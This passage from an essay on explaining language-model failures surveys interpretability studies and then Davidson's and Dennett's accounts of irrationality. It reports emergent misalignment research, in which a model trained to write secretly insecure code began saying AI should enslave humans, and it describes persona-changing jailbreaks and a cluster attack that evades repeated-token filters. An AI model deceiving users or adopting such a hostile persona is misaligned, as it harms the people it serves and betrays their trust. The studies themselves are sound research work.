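which also falls towards zero as $n$ grows. Yona and colleagues proved a stronger result for the whole network. As the repetitions continue, its representation of the last repeated token converges to its representation of that token standing alone. They saw the same convergence in practice when they gave Llama 2 a short prefix followed by "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla" 500 times and measured the output of the first attention layer.

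According to this account, the first layer marks each repeated token as if it were the first in the text. The neurons that normally amplify the first token then amplify all the repeated ones, later layers give them abnormally high attention, and the model departs from its task.

When the researchers set these neurons' output to zero in Llama 2 as it processed long runs of repeated tokens, the abnormally large values shrank. They found similar circuits in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral. The account also implied that different tokens should cause the same failure if the first layer processes them similarly. The researchers built such sequences in what they call a cluster attack, and these also created false sinks. A filter that checks only for repeated tokens would therefore miss this attack.

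Switching the neurons off also shrank the values for the real first token, which would presumably make the model somewhat less fluent. The researchers instead designed a targeted correction. They report that it stops both the breakdown and the cluster attack without harming performance on other tasks. Their mechanism explains why the model departs from the task, but not why it continues with one particular text, such as a passage from its training data.

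### Hostile answers after narrow training

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to coding requests with code that contains security holes and does not tell the user. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave harmful advice. On a selected set of questions, it answered this way about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

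Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against the aims of its developers or users, and "emergent" refers to the spread of this behavior beyond code. In one control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a computer security class. Fine-tuning on these examples did not make the model hostile in other contexts. Insecure code alone is evidently not enough to cause the change. It also matters whether the examples show an assistant deceiving the people it is supposed to help.

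OpenAI proposed a mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by and about many sorts of people, including malicious ones, and acquires features that represent such characters. A malicious character would write code that secretly harms its user, so fine-tuning on such code strengthens the features for that sort of character. Those features then influence the model's answers on every subject.

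The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with individual features to see which would make it misaligned. They named the most effective one the "toxic persona" feature, partly because the pretraining documents that activated it most strongly were quotations from morally dubious characters. Among jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training, it responded most to those that tried to change the character the assistant was playing. Because the feature was consistently associated with distinct characters, the researchers interpreted it as representing a simulated person with stable traits rather than a single trait such as rudeness.

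Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, made a similar comparison in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthened features related to jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features in well-behaved models produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 62%. Steering in misaligned models lowered the rate almost to its level before fine-tuning. This is good evidence of causation because steering changed the behaviour in both directions.

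The evidence about where the features come from is weaker. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text linked to the features that had controlled the behaviour. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power. This connects the features with such stories, but showing that the stories produced the features would require changing the pretraining text and checking whether the features still formed.

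OpenAI's researchers also found that further fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of good behaviour restored the misaligned model. It remains unclear why the training algorithm strengthens a broad character when a narrow habit of writing bad code would fit the examples equally well. The broad change may be easier to learn because the character's features already exist, but steering experiments on a finished model cannot determine whether this is the reason.

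### Answers in an unexpected language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language when the user wrote entirely in English. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report it published with the model, examines a case in which a user awake at 3 a.m., drinking vodka and in despair, got a reply in Russian. Signs of Russian appeared inside the model much earlier than the mention of vodka, which might seem the obvious cause.

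The message began "Mom is sleeping in the next room". A feature associated with Russia became active at the word "next", when nothing in the text pointed to any country. Anthropic also fine-tuned a version of the model, called an activation oracle, to describe internal activity in words. At "next" the oracle's description already mentioned Russian, and at "sitting" it described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian. In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the oracle's descriptions referred to that language long before the model wrote anything in it.

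Anthropic's system card described these signs but did not identify a cause. Three months later, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated further in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. It represented the foreign language so persistently, and often before any plausible cue, that they suspected faulty fine-tuning data. Someone might have translated users' messages into English but mistakenly left the answers in the original language. A network trained on such pairs can predict the answer's language only from faint traces of translation in the English, so training would reward it for detecting them. The researchers then looked for such data and found it.

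Anthropic's two accounts of the result differ in confidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the data corroborated their hypothesis, while *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's summary for a wider audience, states that the data caused the behaviour. The discovery is impressive evidence because the researchers predicted an unusual defect before they found it. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the faulty pairs and see whether it still switched languages.

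Their method also calls for some caution. A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first turns a piece of internal activity $h$ into a written description $z$, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared error

$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activity. Nothing in this measure requires the description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contained false details about the text the model was reading, such as quotations that did not appear in it. They were more often right about general themes, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones.

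*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a harsher test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters started training from deliberately implausible descriptions. The resulting autoencoder rebuilt the model's internal activity almost as accurately as one that started from plausible descriptions, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that a description is correct. The conclusion about language switching has more support than accurate reconstruction alone, because the Russia feature and the faulty training data are separate evidence for it.

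If the diagnosis is right, the network is like the one that learned addition from a broken circuit's answers, and the fix is again to correct the examples it learned from.

### Web agents that act on missing page elements

An agent is a language model run repeatedly by a program that carries out the actions the model writes and reports the results to it. Web agents operate websites this way and sometimes try to use a button or search box that the page doesn't have. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, applied most of the standard tools to this failure.

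The researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on live websites. At each step, the program gave the model a list of the actions available on the page, and they counted any action outside the list as hallucinated. Of the 2,071 actions the model took in 300 episodes, 32.6% were hallucinated. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the site of the car dealer CarMax, for example, the model tried to type into a search field that was not on the list. Clicking the "Shop" link would have been a valid action. Many hallucinated actions similarly targeted something called "Search", "Explore" or "Find", and would have been sensible on a different page.

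One probe, trained on the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, scored 0.80 at predicting whether the next action would be hallucinated. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated action as riskier than a randomly chosen valid one, so guessing would give 0.5. The researchers then steered the model along a direction taken from a probe at the point where the model begins to name the page element. This corrected 85% of hallucinated actions and turned 7% of valid ones into hallucinations. At the study's overall rates, about 33 of every 100 actions would be hallucinated. Steering would correct about 28 of these and turn about five valid actions into hallucinations.

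When the researchers changed the prompt's list of actions from JSON, a standard format for structured data, to a numbered list, the probes predicted much less accurately and the steering lost much of its effect. The direction evidently depended partly on the list's format, so it could not simply represent a coming hallucination.

The search for responsible components was less successful. Earlier work on other hallucinations had suggested that the perceptrons outweigh the information that the attention modules bring in from the text. Aghzal and colleagues multiplied the output of each perceptron by ten, one at a time, and added random noise to individual parts of the attention modules. Some of these changes turned valid actions into hallucinated ones, but the results differed from the model's usual hallucinations, which were well formed, such as a search box for a car's make and model. Changing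 one perceptron instead produced a meaningless string of letters and zeros. Damaging a component can therefore cause an error without revealing what causes the errors that occur naturally.

Changing several components together helped only slightly. The best combination strengthened attention in layer 22 and halved the perceptrons' contributions in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of hallucinated actions and spoiled 2.4% of valid ones. Strengthening attention in layer 27 as well corrected only 5.9% of hallucinated actions and spoiled 27.6% of valid ones.

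To find which part of the prompt mattered, the researchers scrambled the model's activity over different stretches of text, restored it layer by layer, and measured how far the probability of the word "Search" recovered. After they scrambled the list of actions, restoring activity in layer 27 raised the probability by up to 0.36. The gain was below 0.02 for the task description and for the start of the page element's name. The list clearly influences the choice, but this result doesn't show which property of the list leads the model to look for a search box. In about half of the valid steps, scrambling the list left the choice unchanged because the agent had used the same page element before and could recover it from the record of its earlier actions.

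Activation patching needs closely matched pairs of prompts, which web agents rarely provide. When Aghzal and colleagues removed the valid action the model had chosen, it hallucinated in only 38% of cases, and after one step the two runs were no longer comparable. A ready-made sparse autoencoder did not help either, because the features that best separated hallucinated from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. They suggest that an autoencoder trained on ordinary text may lack features for things that arise only when a model acts, such as keeping to a plan over several steps.

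### Causes, correlations and repairs

The five investigations support causal claims to different degrees, and only some of them produced a way to correct the behaviour.

| Failure | Evidence for the explanation | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Causal for known-answer features, but only with unusually strong changes | Suppressing the features made the model decline in the case studied |
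| Breakdown when repeating a word | Causal for the sink neurons, with a successful prediction of new failures | Targeted patch |
| Hostile answers | Causal for persona features, correlational for their source in web text | Steering, or fine-tuning on good examples |
| Language switching | Mainly correlational, with a successful prediction about the training data | Faulty data identified |
| Missing page elements | Causal for one direction, with the underlying computation unknown | Steering that depends on the prompt's format |

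Being able to correct a behaviour is weak evidence that anyone understands it. Steering the web agent corrected far more errors than any change based on a proposed circuit, although nobody could say what computation the steering direction belonged to. The good examples that restored OpenAI's misaligned model would have worked just as well if nobody had discovered the toxic persona feature. The repeated-word study comes closest to the standard that Hu and colleagues set for establishing a component's role. It states what each stage does, then uses that account to predict which other inputs should cause failures and to design the repair.

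Most of the mechanisms these studies identified are useful on other inputs. The attention sink helps a model write fluently, and a model that recognises a name can usually say something correct about the person. Features for malicious characters presumably help it continue a novel or understand a threat. Deleting any of these mechanisms would also remove its benefits, whereas replacing a stuck wire loses nothing useful. Language switching may be an exception, because the model seems to have learned it from data that served no purpose.

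The explanations also differ in how much they depend on what the network's activity represents. The breakdown can happen with "poem", "cat" or a nonsense syllable, and one can explain it entirely in terms of positions, averages and large numbers. A bad kernel likewise garbles text on any subject. The false citation, by contrast, depended on the model recognising a particular man's name. The hostile answers depended on meaning even more, since the same insecure code had no such effect when the user had requested it for a class. One could describe the toxic persona feature purely as a list of numbers and still predict what the model would write, but that description would leave out what connects secretly sabotaged code with talk of enslaving humans.

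## The difference between irrational, mistaken and non-rational

A false citation is a mistake and garbled text from a faulty server is the result of a malfunction, but neither seems to deserve the word "irrational", which implies something other than being wrong or broken. In *Problems of Rationality*, a posthumous collection that includes his 1982 essay "Paradoxes of Irrationality", Davidson (2004) held that the non-rational lies outside the scope of reasons, whereas irrationality is a failure "within the house of reason". Only a creature that is rational in many other respects can be irrational, and Davidson wanted to know how such a creature can be.

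### How reasons explain actions

Davidson began with an example of ordinary intentional action. A man walking in a park stumbles on a branch, thinks it may endanger other people, and throws it into a hedge. On the tram home he thinks the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back and puts it where he found it. Apart from the stumble, he does everything for a reason. Each reason combines something he wants, such as removing a danger, with a belief about how to achieve it.

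A belief and a desire explain an action only if they meet two conditions. Their contents must show something desirable about the action, and they must cause it. A man may want to be healthy and believe that jogging will help, but if he really jogs to meet his neighbour, his interest in health does not explain his jogging. Reasons are therefore a kind of cause. Davidson added that meeting both conditions is not sufficient, since a belief and a desire can sometimes cause an action without being the reason for it.

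Many other mental states depend on reasons in the same way. We fear poverty because we believe it will bring things we consider bad, and we hope for rain because we believe it will help the crops. So once we call something a belief, a fear or an intention, it makes sense to ask what supports it.

### Causes that are not reasons

Davidson described irrationality as a case in which "there is a mental cause that is not a reason" for what it causes. He imagined a young man who very much wishes he had a well-turned calf and, because of this wish, comes to believe that he has one. The belief gives him pleasure, so he has a reason to want to hold it, but his wish is not evidence about the shape of his leg.

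Irrationality requires a cause that is a mental state with content. If a passing bird causes someone to believe that a bird is flying past, the bird is a cause of the belief but could never have been a reason for it. If the person believes instead that an aeroplane is flying past, the belief is false, but the question of rationality still does not arise. Davidson classed such "blind forces" as non-rational. The faulty configuration that put Thai words into some of Claude's English answers was such a cause, since it had no content that could support or fail to support a word.

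A person can also be irrational because a reason fails to cause what it should. Someone who accepts evidence against a belief, and sees that the evidence is strong, ought to give up the belief or at least hold it less firmly, and is irrational if he does neither.

### False beliefs and inconsistent beliefs

Davidson distinguished irrationality from mere error with a story about himself. One afternoon in Princeton, he returned from work to what he thought was his house and found his neighbour's wife inside. She offered him a drink, which slightly startled him, but he thought she was being kind. He noticed that someone had rearranged the furniture, as his wife sometimes did, and that much of it was new. Eventually he realised that the room was a mirror image of his own living room and that he had walked into the house next door.

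His belief that he was at home was false, but Davidson did not think it was irrational in itself. He argued that no single factual belief is irrational, however strange it seems to others. A person who believes that his lottery ticket will win may have inside information. But if he also believes that the ticket has one chance in a million and accepts that his confidence should follow the odds, the combination is irrational.

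Davidson judged that he had made more than a factual error. He accepted that a person who has to invent odd explanations for what he sees should consider other hypotheses, but he had failed to do so. He had also revised many small beliefs to protect one large one. He had violated his own standards without noticing.

On this account, an observer cannot tell whether a false answer is irrational without knowing what else the believer accepts. Claude was mistaken when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write, but the published experiments do not show that this answer conflicted with anything else the model took to be true, or with a standard of evidence it accepted.

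### Acting against one's own judgement

The hardest case for Davidson was akrasia, or weakness of will, in which someone intentionally acts against his own judgement of what is best. Suppose the man on the tram weighs the danger of the branch against the time and trouble of going back. He concludes that, all things considered, he should go home, but he goes back anyway.

According to Plato, Socrates held that no one willingly acts against what he knows to be best, and that people who seem to do so are ignorant of what is best. Davidson used the name "Plato Principle" for the general doctrine that no intentional action can be internally irrational. If the doctrine is true, there are no such actions to explain, but most people think they have seen or done them.

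The Medea Principle, at the other extreme, says that people act against their better judgement only when an alien force overwhelms their will. Davidson named it after the mother in Greek tragedy who begs her own hand not to murder her children. On this view, the man in the park did not really act. An impulse moved him, much as another person might have pushed him, and we could blame him only for not resisting hard enough. Aristotle suggested a third explanation, that the akratic person loses active awareness of part of what he knows. Davidson accepted that alien impulses and such lapses occur. But in a clear case of akrasia, the man acts intentionally and knows all along that he has a better option.

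The man's irrationality depends on his accepting the principle that he ought to do what he judges best, all things considered. Without that principle, his judgement and his action do not conflict. He judges that going home is better in the light of all his reasons, which is a conditional judgement. Going back expresses an unconditional judgement in favour of going back, which does not contradict the conditional one.

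His desire to move the branch then plays two roles. First, it is a consideration in favour of going back, which other considerations outweigh. Second, it causes him to override his principle. The desire gives him a motive for ignoring the principle, but the danger from the branch is not an argument against it. In this second role, the desire is a mental cause but not a reason. Davidson thought that if the man had never accepted the principle, he would not be irrational by his own standards, and we could explain his behaviour by saying that one desire was stronger than another.

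### A mind divided into parts

Davidson used cases involving two people to explain how one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it. In one, he grows a beautiful flower because he wants you to come into his garden. You see it, want a closer look and come in. His desire caused yours but was not a reason for it, and you may not even have known about it. Nobody is irrational here, because the desires belong to different minds and one doesn't have to be a reason for the other.

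Davidson proposed that something similar can happen within one person. A mind can contain partly independent parts, each with beliefs, desires and expectations that are more coherent than those of the whole mind. In the man on the tram, one part supports going home and another supports going back. A state in one part can affect the other by causing a change in it without being a reason for that change.

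Davidson took the general idea from Freud but needed much less of Freud's theory. The parts of the mind may overlap, they are not little people, and nothing in them has to be unconscious. In a standard case, the akratic person knows what he is doing and admits that it is irrational. Davidson acknowledged that the proposal leaves much unexplained, including why the division developed and how it leads to the action. Since he drew the boundary wherever the usual rational connections between mental states break down, the irrational behaviour alone cannot confirm that the parts exist. The proposal is a how-possibly account by the standards that philosophers apply to mechanisms.

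Davidson also admitted that his scheme is not sufficient for irrationality. If humming a tune helps someone remember a name, one mental state has caused another without being a reason for it, but nobody would call that irrational. His more important example is self-improvement. A person may disapprove of one of his own desires and work to change it. The desire itself provides no reason for the change, because the reason comes from values outside it. We tend to admire this ability, and some philosophers have thought it the essence of rationality. This limit of the scheme matters for language models, which have learned countless associations between words. If every association that isn't a reason made a system irrational, almost everything they do would count as irrational.

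The philosopher John Heil objected in 1989 that we can explain akrasia without dividing the mind. In his example, a man insults Wayne although he judges it best not to. Heil suggested that a desire's power to move a person can be out of proportion to the importance that person gives it. The man ranks his desire to insult Wayne low, but it is strong, so he acts on it. Heil found Davidson's account "gratuitously complex" by comparison.

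In *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, Amen replies that Heil describes the akratic act but misses what makes it puzzling. The man can strongly desire something he ranks low without contradiction. The puzzle arises because he also holds the principle that he should follow his best judgement. On Davidson's view, anyone who attributes an open contradiction to a single undivided mind has misinterpreted it. We can attribute both the principle and his intention to act against it to the man if we place them in different parts of his mind. Amen argues that Heil's alternative fails, but does not claim to have fully proved that the division is necessary.

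The defence is weaker than it first appears. In a passage that Amen quotes, Heil does mention the man's acceptance of the principle as part of what makes his intention irrational. The defence also assumes that a single mind cannot hold an open contradiction, which a critic of Davidson might deny. Heil's own model may also involve a modest division of the mind, since whatever ranks the man's desires must differ from whatever gives them their strength.

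### Rationality in AI research

AI researchers usually define rationality by success in pursuing a goal. An agent is rational if it acts to achieve the best outcome or, when it is uncertain, the best expected outcome. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$$

where $s$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability of each outcome if the agent does $a$, and $U(s)$ is its value to the agent.

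Suppose that the man on the tram puts the chance of an injury from the branch at 1% and the harm at 100 units. Going back would prevent the injury but take time and trouble worth 3 units. Going home has an expected utility of −1 and going back has one of −3, so he should go home. If he wrongly puts the chance at 10%, going home has an expected utility of −10 on his estimate, so he is mistaken but not irrational if he goes back. If he estimates the chance correctly, concludes that he should go home and still goes back, he is akratic.

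The calculation can also hide akrasia. Some economists infer what people want from what they choose. An economist who sees the man go back could conclude that he values preventing an injury at more than 300 units, which would make the trip worthwhile. This conclusion treats his choice as rational and ignores his own judgement that it was not.

Wishful thinking can also be rational on this approach. If the young man's only goal is pleasure, and a false belief about his calf gives him pleasure and does him no harm, acquiring the belief maximises his utility. Davidson still considers the belief irrational, because the wish does not support it.

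Even AI researchers don't agree on a single definition of rationality. In their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) report that some researchers assess how an agent reasons and others assess only what it does. They also describe four goals distinguished by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which a chess program can illustrate.

| Goal | What the program does |
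|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Always plays the move with the highest expected utility |
| Calculative rationality | Would eventually find that move, but perhaps after its time has run out |
| Bounded rationality | Plays the first move it finds that is good enough |
| Bounded optimality | Plays as well as any program could with the same computing resources |

A program can lose a game and still be bounded-optimal. Some behaviour that looks irrational serves a goal. For example, a program that learns from rewards, as in reinforcement learning, may try actions at random because it could otherwise miss a better strategy.

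Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that language models are trained to predict the next token, while people judge their text as they would judge human speech. A model can therefore do well by the first standard and seem irrational by the second, which they call the GenAI Evaluation Paradox. A claim that a model is irrational needs to specify the standard, and on Davidson's account that standard has to be one the model itself accepts, not merely a goal of its developer or user.

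### How irrational a believer can be

Davidson's account applies only to something that has beliefs and desires, and he thought that having them requires a good deal of rationality. We cannot make sense of someone's belief that a piece of ice is melting unless they also have many true beliefs about ice, such as that it is cold, solid and made of water. To understand anyone, we have to start by assuming that they are much like us and mostly right. Small inconsistencies are easy to understand on this assumption, but large ones undermine it. When we explain irrational behaviour, we therefore risk explaining it so well that it looks rational, or attributing so much confusion to the person that we lose our grounds for saying what they believe.

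Dennett similarly argued in 1971 that a creature's beliefs must normally be true and that what it says must normally match what it believes. In his view, a species could not evolve a faculty for false beliefs and later abandon it as useless, because a faculty that produced mostly false beliefs would not be a faculty for belief.

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011, first published in 1981) objected that people hold irrational beliefs and desires all the time and that we have no trouble describing them. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich too little change, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. In another example, a man with a severe chocolate allergy wants a chocolate bar and eats it, although he knows that a single taste will give him painful hives for a week. Stich argued that an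 ideally rational system could not have such a desire, so Dennett's theory would stop us from saying that the man has it, even though he obviously does.

Stich also thought that we need the idea of imperfect reasoning to assign blame. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that causes an explosion. His data logically implied an equation that every competent engineer would recognise as a warning, but nobody knew the theorem needed to derive the equation until a mathematician proved it six months later, so Oscar has a good excuse. Otto's job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. He remembers the instruction and sees the light, but it never occurs to him to give the order, so he has no excuse. An ideal reasoner would have drawn both conclusions, so the idea of perfect reasoning cannot explain why we excuse Oscar but not Otto.

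Stich proposed that we compare believers with ourselves instead of with an ideal. We easily understand mistakes that we can imagine making. When someone fails in a way that is alien to us, we look for a hidden motive, and if such failures multiply, we become reluctant to attribute beliefs to them at all. The proposal explains much of how we ordinarily attribute beliefs, but it makes our judgments depend on what is familiar to us, a consequence Stich accepted and called parochial. For example, a language model that breaks down after repeating "poem" too often fails in a way that no healthy person does. By Stich's test, this would count against its having beliefs even if it reasoned well about everything else.

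The two philosophers also disagreed about what beliefs are. For Dennett, we can attribute beliefs to a system without claiming anything definite about its internal workings. Stich thought that beliefs are internal states that help cause behaviour, so research on the brain could show that there are none. He cited Dennett's own concession that we would revise our opinion of some apparent people if they turned out to be puppets controlled remotely by Martians. But their behaviour would be as predictable as before, so on Dennett's theory the discovery should make no difference. If Stich is right, interpretability research bears directly on whether a model has beliefs, whereas on Dennett's early view a model has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well.

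In his reply, *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), Dennett returned to the lemonade stand. He agreed that the boy had made a mistake, but pointed out that we can predict his reaction when a customer mentions it. The boy will be surprised and embarrassed, and he will hand over the missing coins. These predictions treat him as a rational person who wants to be honest and knows some arithmetic. Dennett argued that the boy's beliefs can't explain the mistake itself. It is hard to say exactly what he believed about the sum at that moment, and no answer makes the wrong step sensible. We have to explain the mistake at a lower level, by asking how he calculates.

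With this reply, rationality remains the background to belief, but we can still say most of what Stich needed for everyday purposes. We can say that the boy believed he had given the right change, that he was wrong, and that he is bad at sums. Dennett's point about the slip also fits how engineers who look inside a network usually explain a wrong step. They describe how the network computes and do not look for a further belief that would justify the step.

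Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, offered a more precise compromise. He rejected ideal rationality because every real thinker has limited time and memory. A truth table, the simplest mechanical test of whether a set of statements is consistent, needs $2^n$ rows for $n$ independent statements. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years to test 100 statements. Hoek notes in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* that only someone who is not ideally rational has a reason to buy a calculator.

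But Cherniak also rejected theories that require no rationality. On one such theory, an agent believes whatever it would affirm. It could then believe any number of contradictions and draw no conclusions from them, and we could predict nothing from its beliefs except what it would affirm. This matters for chatbots because they will affirm a great many things, and affirming a sentence is not enough for believing it if the sentence has no influence on anything else the system does.

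Cherniak's condition is that an agent with beliefs and desires must attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that seem appropriate given them, and must draw some of the sound and useful inferences. Suppose a man is said to believe that a dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that he is standing below the dam. If he never draws the obvious conclusion or any other useful one from his beliefs, he does not really have them. Cherniak added that an agent must not do too many inappropriate things, because a creature that behaves at random will eventually do something that suits any given belief.

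Cherniak did not say how many inferences are enough. His companion paper *Feasible Inferences* (1981, online 2022) describes the required ability as a cluster: an agent must be able to make some inferences, but very little follows about which ones. This standard leaves room for machines whose strengths and weaknesses differ from ours and may be the most useful one for them, but it also leaves many borderline cases.

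Delusions put more pressure on the idea that belief requires rationality. A person with Capgras delusion insists that an impostor has replaced a husband or wife. Some philosophers deny that this is a belief, because the person holds it against all the evidence, does not fit it into the rest of what he thinks, and often fails to act on it, for example by calling the police. Lisa Bortolotti, in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009), replied that ordinary beliefs have the same defects. People keep their superstitions and prejudices in the face of good evidence, contradict themselves and fail to act on what they sincerely say. If those are beliefs, she argued, irrationality alone cannot disqualify delusions. (Whether a delusion is an illness is a separate matter.)

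Her argument is persuasive about particular beliefs, but it does not show that a mind could be irrational throughout. Most people with a delusion still know what a husband is, and can find their way home and draw ordinary conclusions about other subjects, so they easily meet Cherniak's condition. A machine could likewise hold a badly irrational belief, provided enough of its other states guided its behaviour sensibly.

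### Four robots at a closed bridge

According to Marcia Cavell's introduction to his essays, Davidson also thought that a typed conversation could not show that a computer meant anything by its words. In his view, meaning requires a history of dealing with other people and with objects in the world. A robot that moves among objects is therefore an easier test than a chatbot. For example, four delivery robots might each drive up to a closed bridge even though a nearby tunnel is open.

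One robot has a map from last week that shows the bridge as open. This robot is mistaken. Its route makes sense given its goal and its information, and nothing in that information suggested that the map was out of date.

Another robot has correctly chosen the tunnel, but a short circuit locks its steering and it rolls towards the bridge. That movement is non-rational because the short circuit has no content, so it cannot be a good or bad reason for the movement.

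The irrational robot chooses routes by estimating probabilities. Its own rule is that only evidence may change an estimate. Its camera and traffic reports give a 30% chance that the bridge is open. The robot would earn a large bonus for a fast delivery, which requires crossing the bridge. The stored value of the bonus raises the estimate to 80%, and the robot sets off for the bridge. If we grant that it has beliefs and desires, this is wishful thinking of the kind Davidson described, because the bonus makes an open bridge desirable but is not evidence that the bridge is open. Anyone who denies that the robot has beliefs would have to call this a design fault instead.

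A robot controlled by a language model might write that the bridge is closed and the tunnel is the better route, then drive to the bridge. This may be akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement. But the written sentence may have no influence on the robot's choices, in which case it does not express a judgement that the robot could act against. If it does express one, the robot is irrational when a competing goal overrides that judgement, but the cause is non-rational when a software bug loses the instruction to take the tunnel. An observer with only the sentence and a record of the journey could not tell which had happened.

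## Whether a mechanical explanation rules out irrationality

The short circuit that locked the delivery robot's steering made its movement non-rational. Supporters of the exclusion argument think that every machine failure is like this one, because engineers could in principle explain each of them without mentioning what the machine believed or wanted. Their argument has three premises:

1. Every machine failure has a complete physical or computational explanation.
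2. If something has a complete explanation of that kind, beliefs and reasons do not explain it.
3. Only what beliefs and reasons explain can be irrational.

If all three are true, no machine failure is irrational.

### Explanations in principle and in fact

Every failure plausibly has a complete explanation, whether or not anybody has found it. An engineer who saved a language model's weights, the prompt, the random numbers and the order of the additions could replay a conversation and print every calculation behind a strange word, although nobody could follow the printout. But the engineer could print the same kind of record for a correct answer. If such a record rules out irrationality, it also rules out rationality, and reasons apply to the best chess program no more than to a falling stone.

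People have found far fewer explanations than exist in principle. Anthropic's engineers found the faulty configuration that put Thai words into English answers, whereas Aghzal and colleagues corrected most of a web agent's invented actions without learning what computation had produced them. The exclusion argument has to be about all the explanations that exist in principle, and the dispute is then about whether such explanations leave any room for reasons. If only known explanations counted, the Thai-word failure would have been irrational until the engineers found its cause and would then have stopped being irrational. Their discovery may change what we are entitled to say about the failure, but it can't change what the failure was.

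### Brains are mechanisms too

If mechanical explanations leave no room for irrationality in a machine, they should leave none in a person whose movements physiology could completely explain. Norman Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, accepted this consequence. He imagined a man with his hand on a doorknob as the knob turns and the door opens. If a hidden electric device opened the door, and turning the knob had nothing to do with it, the man did not open the door. If another device turned the knob, he did not turn it either. He can still say that he moved his hand. But if a theory of the nervous system fully explained the hand's motion without mentioning his intention, Malcolm concluded, we could no longer rightly say even that. He also concluded that if the theory covered everyone, nobody would have intentions, desires or beliefs.

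Malcolm then argued that nobody could consistently assert such a theory. To assert something is to utter a sentence intentionally, so asserting that there is no intentional behaviour is itself a counterexample. This does not show that the theory is false, because it could have been true of every creature in the universe. In a closing note, Malcolm admitted that he was not entirely convinced and did not think he had proved that a movement cannot have both a complete physiological explanation and a complete explanation by purposes. He hoped his paper would provoke a good defence of the view that it can.

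Applying the exclusion argument only to machines requires a relevant difference between circuits and brains. The difference might be consciousness, or the history of dealing with people and objects that Davidson thought meaning required. But then machines would lack beliefs because they lack consciousness or such a history, and the mechanical explanations of their failures would no longer matter.

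Dennett (1973), in *Mechanism and Responsibility*, rejected Malcolm's principle and tried to explain its appeal. In his example, a man seems normal except that he never says the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred, and a layman suspects a bet. Then a neurosurgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain, and both other explanations fail. Dennett thought people generalise from a biased sample of such cases when they infer that a mechanical explanation always defeats an explanation by reasons, since they mostly look for physical explanations when something has broken.

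He compared this with predicting whether a desk calculator will give 108 for 18 times 6. We can do the sum ourselves and say yes. If the owner has just dropped the calculator, we have to examine its parts instead, and we give up the assumption that it works as designed "not as false but as question-begging". If the parts turn out to be sound, the physical explanation also yields 108, and the answer is still correct even though the machine had to print it.

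The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre had offered a deeper reason for thinking that the two explanations conflict. He argued that behaviour is rational only if a relevant consideration could change it, and that behaviour caused by the state of someone's glands will happen whatever anyone says to him. Dennett replied that presenting an argument is a physical event, which moves the air and alters the hearer's brain. A person whose behaviour has physical causes may therefore still be open to argument, because an argument would have changed those causes. The test is whether an input affects behaviour as information or by bypassing the person's understanding. If someone creeps up behind a friend and yells "flinch, please!", the friend will flinch, but not because he understood the request and agreed to it.

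Simple mechanisms count against rationality. Dennett retold an experiment on the digger wasp *Sphex*, which drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to fetch the cricket. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times. Dennett argued that designers could keep adding routines to handle such tricks, but any finite mechanism would still respond rigidly in some situations. This shows only that mechanical creatures are imperfectly rational, as we already know people are.

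Dennett's argument convincingly shows that reasons can explain correct answers, but the exclusion argument is about failures. On Dennett's own view, reasons cannot explain a lapse such as the boy giving the wrong change at the lemonade stand. Similarly, we can explain a calculator's correct answer of 108 both physically and by reasons, but if it prints 107 instead, only the physical explanation seems to remain. An advocate of the exclusion argument could therefore accept everything Dennett wrote about the desk calculator and still claim that reasons have no part in explaining a mistake.

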